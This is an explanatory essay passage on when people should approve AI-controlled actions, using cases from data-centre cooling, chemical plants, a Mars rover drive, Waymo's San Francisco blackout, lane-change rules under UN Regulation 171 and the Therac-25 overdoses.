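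The later system chooses settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If a person needed one minute to check each change and two minutes to make it, keeping up would take more than 14 hours a day. This is only an illustration, since neither post gives the number of recommendations that operators received or turned down.

The operators' complaint is weaker evidence against two-key approval than it may seem, because they were carrying out the AI's recommendations by hand, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. At level 5, the AI acts once a person approves, so a single tap would have replaced the two minutes of adjusting equipment. Operators would still have spent nearly five hours a day checking. Google skipped level 5, so its experience doesn't show whether operators would have accepted it.

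### Five minutes under direct control

Every five minutes, the AI reads the cooling system's sensors and predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discards actions in which it has low confidence and those that would break safety limits set by the operators. It chooses whichever of the remaining actions should use the least energy and sends them to the data centre. The control system on site checks them against its own limits and carries them out without human approval.

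Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The greenhouse examples in the table are additions.

| Mechanism | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|
| The AI estimates its uncertainty and drops doubtful actions | It leaves a vent alone if it can't predict the effect |
| Two systems verify each action | The AI and the vent controller both check the 30 percent limit |
| Software continuously monitors the safety limits | It watches the air temperature after the vents move |
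| Breaking a limit triggers a switch to a neutral state | The vents return to a preset position |
| The switch is gradual | The vents move there slowly |
| The AI and the site stay in constant communication | The site notices when the connection drops |
| Ordinary control rules are ready as a backup | A thermostat takes over the vents |
| A person can override the AI at any time | The grower's setting replaces the AI's |

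The on-site check is valuable because it still works when the AI in the cloud has reasoned badly. But it may not help if both systems rely on the same faulty thermometer. Gamble and Gao do not say whether the on-site system has its own sensors.

Operators can leave AI control whenever they like, which makes this management by exception. Dekker and Woods found that people struggle to decide when to step in, but the decision is easier here because an operator who leaves AI control doesn't have to run the cooling by hand. The system switches smoothly to its ordinary rules, and if the alarm was false, it only uses some extra electricity. A grower who takes over the heating at 2 a.m. has to run it by hand unless someone has installed a thermostat.

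Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. People therefore set the limits instead of judging each action. That seems sensible for cooling, where actions are frequent and easy to reverse, but it depends on people choosing the right limits beforehand.

### Why the savings don't settle the matter

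Google reported savings of up to 40 percent when the AI advised operators, and of 12 percent rising to about 30 percent when it controlled the cooling directly. The ten-percentage-point difference cannot be attributed to removing the operators, because almost everything else changed too.

| | Advice, 2016 | Direct control, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported saving | Up to 40% | 12% at launch, about 30% nine months later |
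| What Google measured | Energy used for cooling | Energy used per unit of cooling delivered |
| Compared with | The same site with recommendations switched off | Historical performance before AI control |
| Where | One live data centre | Multiple data centres |

The choice of baseline could reverse the comparison between AI advice and direct AI control. In the published description, "before AI control" could mean before the site had any AI, or just before direct control, when operators were already following the AI's advice. Suppose a site used 100 units of energy for cooling before it had any AI, and advice cut this to 60. A 30 percent saving from direct control would bring the figure to 70 under the first reading, which is worse than advice, or to 42 under the second, which is better.

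The rise from 12 to 30 percent is also hard to interpret. Google credits it to the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million examples over the same months. But the period included a winter, and one operator praised the AI's use of cold weather. The figures are twelve-month trailing averages, so strong winter results would still have raised the July figure.

### Two buildings on alternate days

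A better test is to switch between two arrangements at the same site. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) did this at a university cooling plant and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. However, they compared AI with ordinary control rules, not with human approval.

For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and a set of rules from Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The researchers, who worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, left out the two hours after each switch, when the previous controller might still have affected the equipment. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The equipment used 9 percent less energy under the AI than under the rules at one site and 13 percent less at the other.

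This is much stronger evidence of savings than the data-centre figures. The main weakness is that the tests ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the AI did better in cool weather, so the saving over a full year may be smaller.

Luo and colleagues call the AI's outputs "recommendations", but no operator had to accept them. The building's control system applied its own safety checks to each action, sometimes changed it, and passed it to the equipment. So when an AI is said to "recommend" settings, either a person or software may be accepting them.

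The study also shows how much work it can take to define an operating envelope. The AI had to obey 59 limits on its actions, such as the range for a water temperature setting, and 24 limits on later measurements, which it could only try to predict. Building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but found it very hard to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action at all. Others were so tight that control by the ordinary rules also violated them.

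One good reason to keep approval for unusual actions is that a grower might never think to write the rule "do not open the north vents while the neighbour is burning leaves", but would refuse a proposal to open them on seeing the smoke.

Faulty sensors could also mislead an approver. The buildings' temperature sensors drifted over time, and the AI learned to correct for some of the error. A person who compared its actions with the uncorrected readings might have rejected a correct action.

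*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these two experiments as evidence for reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of actions. It excludes Google's data centres because including them would require a public primary source showing that their controller used this method rather than predictive control, which plans ahead using a model. Luo and colleagues, however, describe their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The public record still leaves the type of controller in question more than eight years after Google's switch, though the type makes no difference to who approves an action.

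### From typing in the settings to letting go

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, also moved from advice to direct control, and the supplier published more about how the operators reacted. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from liquids with nearly the same boiling point. The existing automation couldn't manage two valves on the separation column, so operators adjusted them by hand.

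Yokogawa (2022), the supplier, reports that the AI first learned on a simulator of the plant. Engineers then compared its choices with live data and past operating records, including those from periods when something had gone wrong, and asked experienced operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. During this evaluation, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves. The AI controlled the valves directly only after the evaluation, with the plant's existing interlocks in place and a plan for what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

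The AI ran the valves for 35 days in early 2022, and Yokogawa reports that "basically, no human intervention was required". The AI could be stopped at any time, which would return the plant to its normal controls. Yet several operators telephoned during the trial to ask if it was all right to stop it. They were nervous because the AI was doing things with the valves that they had never thought of.

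Those calls reveal a weakness in the right to exit, because an operator who feels obliged to ask permission will stop the AI later than the safety plan assumes. A plant that relies on this right should tell operators clearly that they can stop the AI first and explain afterwards.

The calls also suggest that requiring approval here would have sacrificed a lot of benefit. The operators couldn't easily tell whether a strange-looking action was a mistake or an improvement, so if they had been approving each setting, they might have rejected some of the AI's best ones. In the cost condition for approval, this means a high f, the share of good proposals wrongly rejected, and a large benefit lost with each wrong rejection.

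Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant's owner formally adopted the AI after almost a year of testing. To maintain the liquid level, the AI used 40 percent less steam than manual control had, and Yokogawa observed no problems. By the rule of three, a full year without a serious failure shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that such failures happen less often than about once every four months. That evidence may be acceptable for two valves behind working interlocks, but it would be poor support for removing the interlocks.

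Yokogawa compares steam use under direct AI control only with steam use under the older manual method. A comparison with the period when operators typed in the AI's settings would have been more useful. The plant had the same AI and the same valves then, so the difference could have shown what it gained by removing the person between them.

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several AI agents were directly controlling the removal of acidic gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies introduced the agents in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 percent less electricity. Operators also intervened much less often. Yokogawa presents this as a benefit, and it probably is one, but it could also mean that operators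 had stopped looking for reasons to intervene. The evaluation was still under way when the company published these figures.

### Plants that kept a person in between

Evonik says operators make the final decision on settings recommended by AI at its chemical plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. The company simulated more than a million operating situations and trained AI models to reproduce the results in seconds. A dashboard shows the operators which settings should save energy while keeping the product within specification. In one process, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6 percent.

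Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that this figure, taken from a paper published in October 2026, is an average since the dashboard was introduced in late 2024. Evonik is also developing a way to send the AI's results to the plant controls automatically, so it may soon follow Google. It could produce the missing comparison by alternating between the two methods for a few months.

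Evonik's 6 percent and Yokogawa's 40 percent come from different processes with different starting points, so they don't show that direct control caused the difference. Evonik's operators also chose which recommendations to follow. If they followed half of them, the 6 percent is the result of the AI and the operators together, and following all of them might have saved more or damaged the product.

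TotalEnergies is testing an AI from the automation company Honeywell that gives warnings about a refinery unit in Port Arthur, Texas. According to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, the AI forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm, and operators had time to take corrective action. Twelve minutes is enough to check a second instrument or call a colleague, which many approval steps don't allow. But the figures don't include false warnings. If only five of 500 warnings were correct, operators would learn to ignore them.

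Another Honeywell system, at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, goes further by making automated decisions as well as recommendations, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). The article doesn't specify which actions need approval. Honeywell expects the system to let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. That could help while the AI is right, but a beginner who depends on it for knowledge would find it hard to notice its mistakes.

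WAM's *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (2026) says the trial's headline results "indicate the potential" for up to 20 percent more efficiency and 20 percent less downtime. These figures are projections from a proof of concept, not gains the plant had already made.

### An AI-planned drive on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used two-key approval when its Perseverance rover drove along routes planned by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, on 8 and 10 December 2025. A bad route can do permanent damage, as when an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. But two-key approval suits rover driving much better than it suits cooling, because a parked rover can usually wait for a better plan, and there is one plan to check for a whole drive instead of one every five minutes.

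NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the AI studied orbital images and ground slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and planned a path with waypoints. It also wrote the drive commands, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed the route before sending it.

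The engineers made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground photographs that Claude hadn't seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the engineers divided the route there more precisely. The grower with the worn pH probe lacked this kind of independent evidence. The simulation helped find commands that the rover couldn't carry out safely, but a simulation built on the same orbital images might have missed the same ripples.

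Once the rover received the plan, it drove without further approval. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach it, so nobody on Earth could have steered it in time. People had approved the route, and the rover's older navigation system, AutoNav, made the small corrections needed to avoid obstacles between the waypoints.

The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second, and Anthropic reports that it followed the planned path. Two successes are very weak evidence of reliability. Even if the chance of failure were 75 percent per drive, both drives would succeed about 6 percent of the time. The drives also tested the route after the engineers had corrected it, so we can't tell from them how the AI's original version would have done.

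Anthropic, which has an interest in the claim, reports that JPL's engineers expect Claude to halve the time needed to plan a route. Their estimate illustrates how two-key approval can save labour even when people check everything, because correcting a route takes less time than planning one from scratch, provided the corrections stay minor.

### How much freedom operators allow in 2026

Timo Lindfors, who heads the network business at the IT company Advania, knew of no Finnish industrial network in which AI made changes without human approval. The Finnish trade publication ETN reported this in an article on Advania's market survey of industrial networks. These networks carry data between machines and control systems, and a bad change to one can stop production or make a plant unsafe.

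Companies use AI to monitor networks, find faults and plan changes. They want it to explain what it intends to do, why, and what the risks are. Then either a person makes the change (level 4) or the AI makes it with permission (level 5). In many critical settings, a second expert must check even a change proposed by a human expert, so requiring a check on an AI's proposals is not a special burden.

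Lindfors stresses being able to undo mistakes. Before any change, the AI should present a plan for reversing it. Companies should first give the AI only tasks whose effects they can contain, and can loosen the limits as it proves reliable. Later systems might simulate changes beforehand, or have another AI detect any damage and restore the old settings.

Any proposal would benefit from a written undo plan. For a vent, it might be "close by 3 percent". For the acid, it might be "drain the main tank before irrigation starts at 11:00", so the grower knows the dose can be reversed until then. If the AI can't write a workable plan, the gate should treat the action as irreversible.

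The plan for reversing an action also has to work after the action has gone wrong. A network change can cut the connection needed to reverse it, just as a power failure can disable the pump needed to drain a tank. Network engineers therefore set a timer on the device itself, which restores the old settings unless somebody confirms the new ones before it runs out.

The survey is modest evidence because Advania sells services in this market, the report doesn't give the number of respondents, and it covers data networks rather than the temperatures and valves of a production process. An analysis by the technology publication TechTarget is consistent with the survey, though. According to TechTarget, industrial AI agents mainly coordinate work, for example by recommending a repair or choosing a technician, and few run in production. Companies still rely on human checks when they can't prove that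 an agent is reliable.

Both accounts are consistent with the direct control at Yokkaichi and Fadhili. Those controllers do one narrow job that engineers could test on a simulator. At Yokkaichi, the AI keeps the liquid within 5 percent of a target level. An agent that can read documents, write commands and reach several systems is much harder to test in advance. Operators seem willing to drop approval for narrow controllers but not yet for general agents. The assistant planned for CERN's detector would combine the two approaches by limiting a general language model to a short list of tested commands.

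### Rejected proposals and failed trials

None of these published accounts gives a detection rate or the number of proposals people rejected. Even a count of rejections would be difficult to interpret, because a rejected action never runs and the plant's records contain no result for it. If operators rejected 100 of 1,000 recommendations, they may have stopped 100 mistakes or discarded 100 improvements because the settings looked unfamiliar.

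The 900 accepted recommendations are similarly hard to evaluate. The product may stay within specification because the recommendations were good, because an interlock blocked the bad ones, or because the plant had enough margin to absorb them.

Companies also choose which trials to announce. Suppose twenty plants install an AI that has no effect, and their energy use varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percent. On average, the plant with the best result will appear to have saved about 9 percent. If only that plant issues a press release, the public will see only the apparent saving. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a 40 percent saving that lasts a year, or for the results from Luo and colleagues' alternating days. But companies can leave out accidents as easily as poor savings, and energy measurements would not reveal them.

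Plants with a good simulator could fill part of this gap cheaply. Evonik's engineers, for example, could run every rejected recommendation and a random sample of accepted ones through their detailed process simulation, and count how many in each group would have wasted steam or spoiled the product. The simulation would miss hazards it doesn't model, such as a leaking valve or a worker in the wrong place, so the operators should also write down why they rejected each recommendation.

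## Cars that ask before they act

A delay at a chemical plant mostly affects the plant itself, but a car that stops to wait for approval can hold up everyone behind it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Some of the driverless taxis that Alphabet's Waymo runs there stopped at dark intersections with their hazard lights on. Part of the problem was that remote staff were slow to answer requests from the cars.

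### What the remote worker decides

Waymo's software already had a rule for dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the software treats the intersection as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and they take turns to cross. Occasionally it also requests a confirmation check before crossing. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* describes the people who answer such questions as a team of "fleet response" agents. At a dark light, the work seems to divide roughly like this:

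| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Is the traffic light out? | The software |
| Does this crossing need a second opinion? | The software |
| Is it right to go ahead? | The agent, but only if the software asks |
| When to move, how fast, and when to brake | The software |

The second row shows the main difference from the acid pump. The greenhouse gate sends every acid dose to the grower for approval because acid is on a fixed list. The car requests approval only when its software is uncertain, as the KnowNo robot does when there are two bowls on the counter. At most traffic lights that are out, the software both proposes and approves the car's next move.

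The car's software may also be able to reject the agent's answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculated that the agents might have been able to reach the cars but had nothing to recommend that the software would accept. Waymo's explanation doesn't mention refusals. There is good reason to allow them, because an agent watching delayed video could miss a cyclist. But each refusal would leave the car where it was and probably send another question to the agents.

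### Seven thousand crossings and a queue

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that Saturday, while the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation. The requests formed a backlog, and the slow answers added to congestion on already jammed streets. Police were directing traffic by hand, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay home. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves, and resumed service a day later.

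The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how often cars blocked traffic while waiting for an answer. A car that waited ten minutes and then crossed safely would presumably count as a success. If cars had long waits at only 1 percent of those lights, that would still be 70 obstructions in a city that was already short of working intersections. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, the waiting times or the number of agents on duty. It also leaves out how often agents told a car not to cross, and without that figure readers can't judge whether the checks prevented enough to justify the delay.

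On an ordinary day, one car might ask about a fallen branch and another about a badly parked lorry, so the questions arrive mostly independently. A power cut makes many cars ask the same question at once, much as the cold front did in the staffing example. Any rule that has an AI ask when it is unsure has this weakness, because unusual conditions tend to make every copy of the AI unsure at the same time.

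Poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse. Smith has seen weak systems for sorting and reassigning requests elsewhere in the industry, but he didn't know whether Waymo's was weak too. Pictures from that day showed some robotaxis blocking others. Suppose car A is stuck behind car B, and A asked first. An agent who answers requests in order approves A's crossing, but A can't move. By the time B has its answer and drives off, A's approval may be out of date, and A would then have to ask again. Answering B first would clear both cars with two answers instead of three, but an agent who sees each car separately can't know that.

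Smith also considered what would have happened if the power cut had disabled wireless communications. In that case, no agent could have answered any car, however many were on duty. Approval by phone or radio needs a backup connection that doesn't depend on the same power supply as the traffic lights.

### A stopped car is not always safe

A car that waits in a traffic lane is an obstacle, unlike the acid pump, which can wait with its power off. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state that an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip. For four years, Smith has pushed for a minimum standard for that condition in SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation.

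He argues that the car's automation level depends on what it does while it waits for help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it belongs at level 4, where the system needs no human driver to fall back on. If it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3, where a person has to be ready to take over. Since nobody sits in the driver's seat of a Waymo taxi, that person would have to be an agent, who may have a long queue of other requests to answer first.

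The earlier timeout rule gives a rough idea of how long a car should wait. Suppose that crossing without an answer carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 crash, an expected loss of $100. If the stopped car delays 20 people by ten minutes each, and their time is worth $30 an hour, the delay also costs $100. A car that is delaying fewer people should keep waiting, while one that is blocking a full bus or an ambulance perhaps should not. (These figures are invented, and putting injuries and lost time on one scale is crude.)

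A third option, better than both, is for the car to pull over first and wait for an answer without blocking anyone. Waymo eventually instructed its whole fleet to do this. A car could do it by itself after waiting a minute, if it could reach a space at the kerb.

### Asking fewer questions

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It is giving the software information about regional power cuts so that the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", which presumably means with fewer requests. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 of them have taken.

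Waymo is widening what the greenhouse example called the operating envelope. This is sensible when hundreds of cars request confirmation for the same reason, because one report of a power cut can resolve all the requests. But the 7,000 crossings support the change less than they seem to. Even if none of them ended in a crash, the rule of three only shows that the crash rate was below about one in 2,300. Agents had also confirmed some of the crossings, probably the most doubtful ones, so the record doesn't show how the cars will perform without that help.

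Another way to reduce the requests would be for a human agent to decide once for many cars. The agent could confirm that the lights are out in a particular district and let every car there treat them as four-way stops until 8 p.m. A mistaken approval would affect all those cars, so the agent should spend much longer on this decision than on one about a single crossing.

Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the outage "a shot across the bow" and said regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal. This is a strong objection to treating the new outage information as a complete fix. After an earthquake the traffic lights would also be dark, but there might be rubble in the road and no phone signal. The cars would have better reasons to ask, but fewer people would be able to answer,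 and crossing "more decisively" could be wrong.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both said companies should meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. A size threshold makes sense because a citywide outage produces about fifty times as many questions from a fleet of 2,500, a size Waymo had exceeded, as from a fleet of 50, even if the cars in both fleets are equally good at crossing intersections.

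California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission said they were looking into the incident. The department was also writing rules requiring remote drivers to meet high standards of "responsiveness". Such a rule should cover the worst hour as well as the yearly average. If a company answers 1,000 requests promptly on each of 364 days, then answers 2,000 late during a power cut on the remaining day, it can report that more than 99 percent of its answers that year were on time.

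### Tesla's lane changes

In a car with a driver, the approver is already present and has only one car to supervise. In late 2018, Tesla released Navigate on Autopilot, which followed a motorway route and suggested lane changes. The driver had to confirm each change with the turn-signal stalk, an arrangement known as management by consent. In April 2019, Tesla let American drivers switch off the confirmation. With confirmation off, the car gave a warning and changed lanes unless the driver intervened, which is management by exception.

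To support the change, Tesla said its staff and early users had driven more than half a million miles without confirmations. That distance is too short to show much about safety. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per half million miles, so a system that crashed twice as often would still have about a one-in-seven chance of driving that far without a crash.

Consumer Reports tested the feature without confirmations in May 2019 and found that it drove much less competently than a person. The car cut in front of others without leaving enough space and sometimes overtook in ways that broke state laws, so the testers often had to step in. The testers were professionals looking for faults, and the software is now seven years old, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that a company may remove the confirmation before the machine is good enough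 to work without it.

### Three kinds of manoeuvre in UN Regulation 171

Tesla could make this change in the United States with a software update, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Many other countries use common UN rules and require official approval before a model goes on sale. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, covers systems that steer and control speed together while the driver remains responsible. It divides manoeuvres such as lane changes into three kinds:

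| Kind | What happens | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands the manoeuvre without a prompt and the system carries it out | The car stays in its lane |
| Driver-confirmed | The system proposes the manoeuvre and the driver confirms it | The car stays in its lane |
| System-initiated | The system gives notice and then acts | The car changes lanes |

A driver-confirmed manoeuvre is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and a system-initiated one is level 6. The rules for driver-confirmed manoeuvres resemble the gate on the acid pump. The system may propose a manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason, must show the request visually, and must give the driver enough time to answer. It may not propose illegally crossing a lane marking, or knowingly force other road users to brake or swerve unreasonably.

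After the driver approves a lane change, the system must check the situation again just before starting the manoeuvre. The path must be clear, the reason for changing lanes must still exist, and the system must predict that it can regain stable control in the new lane. If the driver approves a lane change to pass a slow lorry and the lorry then takes the exit, the approval no longer counts.

Confirmation suits lane changes well because a car that gets no answer can usually stay in its lane. The driver loses a little time behind the lorry or, at worst, misses an exit. Unlike the grower with the faulty probe, drivers can also check for themselves by looking in the mirrors and over their shoulder, so they can spot a motorcycle that the car's cameras have missed.

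Asking the driver to confirm each lane change is also cheap. If a glance and a tap take two seconds and the driver's time is worth $30 an hour, each confirmation costs less than two cents. Confirmation pays for itself if it prevents one $20,000 crash in every 1.2 million lane changes. Crashes that the driver would have prevented anyway by grabbing the wheel don't count, because drivers can still do that when the system acts without confirmation.

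### When the new rules apply

The regulation has allowed more in each version. The original text mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left the section for their requirements blank and marked it "Reserved". The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that votes on these rules, later agreed to remove the references to them because people might misread them. The vote was 41 to 0, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

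The first set of amendments, the 01 series, introduced rules for system-initiated manoeuvres and for periods when the car doesn't ask drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, according to UNECE's *UN R171* (2024). The second set, the 02 series, caused the dispute in 2026. It covers system-initiated manoeuvres both away from highways and during hands-off driving, according to UNECE's April summary, *UN R171* (2026).

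| Version | System-initiated manoeuvres | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No requirements written yet | 22 September 2024 |
| 01 series | On highways | 26 September 2025 |
| 02 series | On all types of road with hands on the wheel, and on highways with hands off | Probably January 2027 |

The regulation defines a highway as a road that is closed to pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The 02 series also uses the term "highway-like road". One proposed definition of this term, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a divided carriageway, and no level crossings or intersections. At a meeting in May 2026, China's expert said that the category didn't fit the Chinese road system, and Norway's expert asked what it would do for safety.

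The UN working party on automated vehicles approved the draft 02 series in January 2026, and the World Forum's administrative committee adopted it in June, as UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) confirms. The series was not yet binding in early October. Under the UN agreement, countries that apply the regulation have six months after formal notification to object. For the 01 series, the United Nations (2025) sent the notification on 26 March, received no objections, and declared the amendments binding from 26 September.

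On a similar timetable, the 02 series would take effect around January 2027. Separate UN rules for fully driverless cars, adopted in the same week of June, take effect then too, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Carmakers will still need approval for each model. UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), a June list of corrections to the 02 series, sets 1 September 2029 as a date from which countries may stop accepting certain approvals, presumably those issued under the older versions.

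### The dispute over removing the confirmation

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objected soon after the January decision. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that drivers pay less attention as the system does more, and that they can't watch a complex machine for long periods and then take over in a split second. The car checks whether drivers are looking ahead but can't tell whether their minds are elsewhere, yet they remain legally responsible for everything it does.

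The regulation's introduction acknowledges most of this. It states that a better system is likely to make drivers trust it more and supervise it less, and that monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind has wandered. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the other safeguards are enough.

Under the regulation, the car may not begin a manoeuvre if it detects that the driver is disengaged, and it must stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings. The driver must be able to override the system at any time. Since its original version, the regulation has required manufacturers to pass audits and road tests, monitor their cars after sale and report safety-critical events to the authorities. The 02 series adds stronger driver monitoring. Regulators also wanted common minimum requirements for systems that carmakers were already developing.

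The regulation lists more comfort and less workload for drivers as benefits of assistance. A carmaker could add that a request for confirmation draws the driver's eyes to a display, and that people who confirm dozens of lane changes a week may start doing it by reflex. Both concerns are reasonable, and the pilots who accepted bad clearances in simulators are a warning against expecting too much from confirmation. But even a driver who confirms by reflex has to do something, while with system-initiated changes, a driver who is daydreaming with open eyes looks the same as one who agrees.

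The time for a veto is also short. According to *Who Is in Control?*, an unofficial post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, the 01 series requires at least three seconds of warning before the car moves sideways. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 92 metres in that time. A car coming up from behind 50 km/h faster would gain 42 metres on it, so a mirror check made at the start of the warning could be out of date by the end. An attentive driver can probably cope, but a driver who first has to work out what the chime means may not.

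Norway's representative welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but had reservations about the rest of the draft. According to UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), he thought hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. Automated driving may let the driver stop watching the road, because the system can handle every situation it is designed for. Driver assistance carries no such guarantee, so a driver who mistakes it for automated driving could leave the road unwatched.

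China's representative asked whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the last one. That explains the frequent amendments but doesn't answer the question. The working party's chair said he expected the regulation to improve safety and would welcome data from all delegations, which suggests that the working party didn't have much data.

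The available crash data don't settle the matter either. *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), an article on the Hungarian motoring site Vezess, reports second-hand on data from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Automatic emergency braking was effective, but adaptive cruise control combined with lane keeping showed no significant reduction in crashes. This is a reason to doubt claims that partial automation makes driving safer, but it doesn't show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous. The reported data also don't compare confirmed lane changes with unconfirmed ones.

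Manufacturers' reports of safety-critical occurrences may help, especially in Europe, where ETSC complains that no central agency investigates these crashes. But the original regulation defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help, or sets off an airbag or a similar device. It doesn't cover a bad lane change that another driver has to brake hard to avoid.

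A carmaker could find out more by randomly choosing which cars must ask for confirmation before changing lanes. Suppose crashes happen in one of every million lane changes with confirmation and two in every million without. Researchers would need about 23 million lane changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If each group had 100,000 cars making two such changes a day, the test would take about four months. Counting hard braking and sudden takeovers would give an earlier answer because they happen much more often than crashes.

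Until someone has that evidence, confirmation is easier to give up on highways than in cities. On a highway, the system doesn't have to deal with cyclists, pedestrians or oncoming traffic, so it can make fewer kinds of mistakes. On a city street, the car may move into a gap that a cyclist is about to enter. The 02 series requires hands on the wheel in cities, which should help drivers correct a bad move, but only after they notice it.

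### One approver for many cars, or one driver in each

Waymo and the makers of driver-assistance systems are both reducing how often a car has to ask for approval, but the people who approve its actions face different problems in each case.

| | Remote agent | Driver in the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Cars to look after | Many | One |
| When the car asks | When its software is unsure | Whenever it proposes a lane change |
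| Evidence | Mainly what the car sends | The road, the mirrors and the car's display |
| If nobody answers | The car may block traffic | The car stays in its lane |
| Main risk | A queue | Inattention |

Waymo has the better reason to cut back on confirmations. Its agents can run out of time when the cars most need them, and the delay harms people who never chose to ride in a robotaxi. A driver can't develop such a backlog, because even in heavy traffic they get requests from only one car. Removing the confirmation from lane changes saves the driver a tap, but they must still watch for mistakes.

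The two changes also differ in who is responsible. No passenger becomes responsible for a crossing when Waymo lets a car cross without asking, but when a carmaker lets a car change lanes without asking, the driver still answers for a manoeuvre they neither requested nor approved. A carmaker confident enough to remove the confirmation could accept liability for the lane changes its system starts, which would also give it a strong reason to count how many go wrong.

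## Approval logs and accident reports

Operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, learned to approve by reflex because the machine often stopped for trivial faults and they could resume treatment by pressing a single key. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and the operator pressed that key during at least three of those treatments.

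### The P key

In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deep ones with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger, because the equipment that produced and shaped the X-rays absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it hit the patient at nearly full strength.

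After a fault, the machine could stop in two ways. A "suspend" required a complete reset. A "pause", for problems the software classed as minor, let the operator resume with the same settings by pressing P, for "proceed". Pressing P was much like approving a proposal, since the machine was ready to continue once a person agreed.

| | Hamilton, July 1985 | Tyler, March 1986 | Yakima, January 1987 |
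|---|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed | "H-tilt", no dose, treatment pause | "Malfunction 54", 6 of 202 units delivered, treatment pause | No dose, then a pause |
| Times the operator pressed P | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Intended dose | About 200 rads is typical | 180 rads | 86 rads |
| Estimated actual dose | 13,000–17,000 rads | 16,500–25,000 rads | 8,000–10,000 rads |

In all three cases the screen suggested that the patient had received too little radiation, so pressing P looked like the way to deliver the rest. At Tyler, the beam had probably overwhelmed the detectors that measured the dose, causing them to give a low reading.

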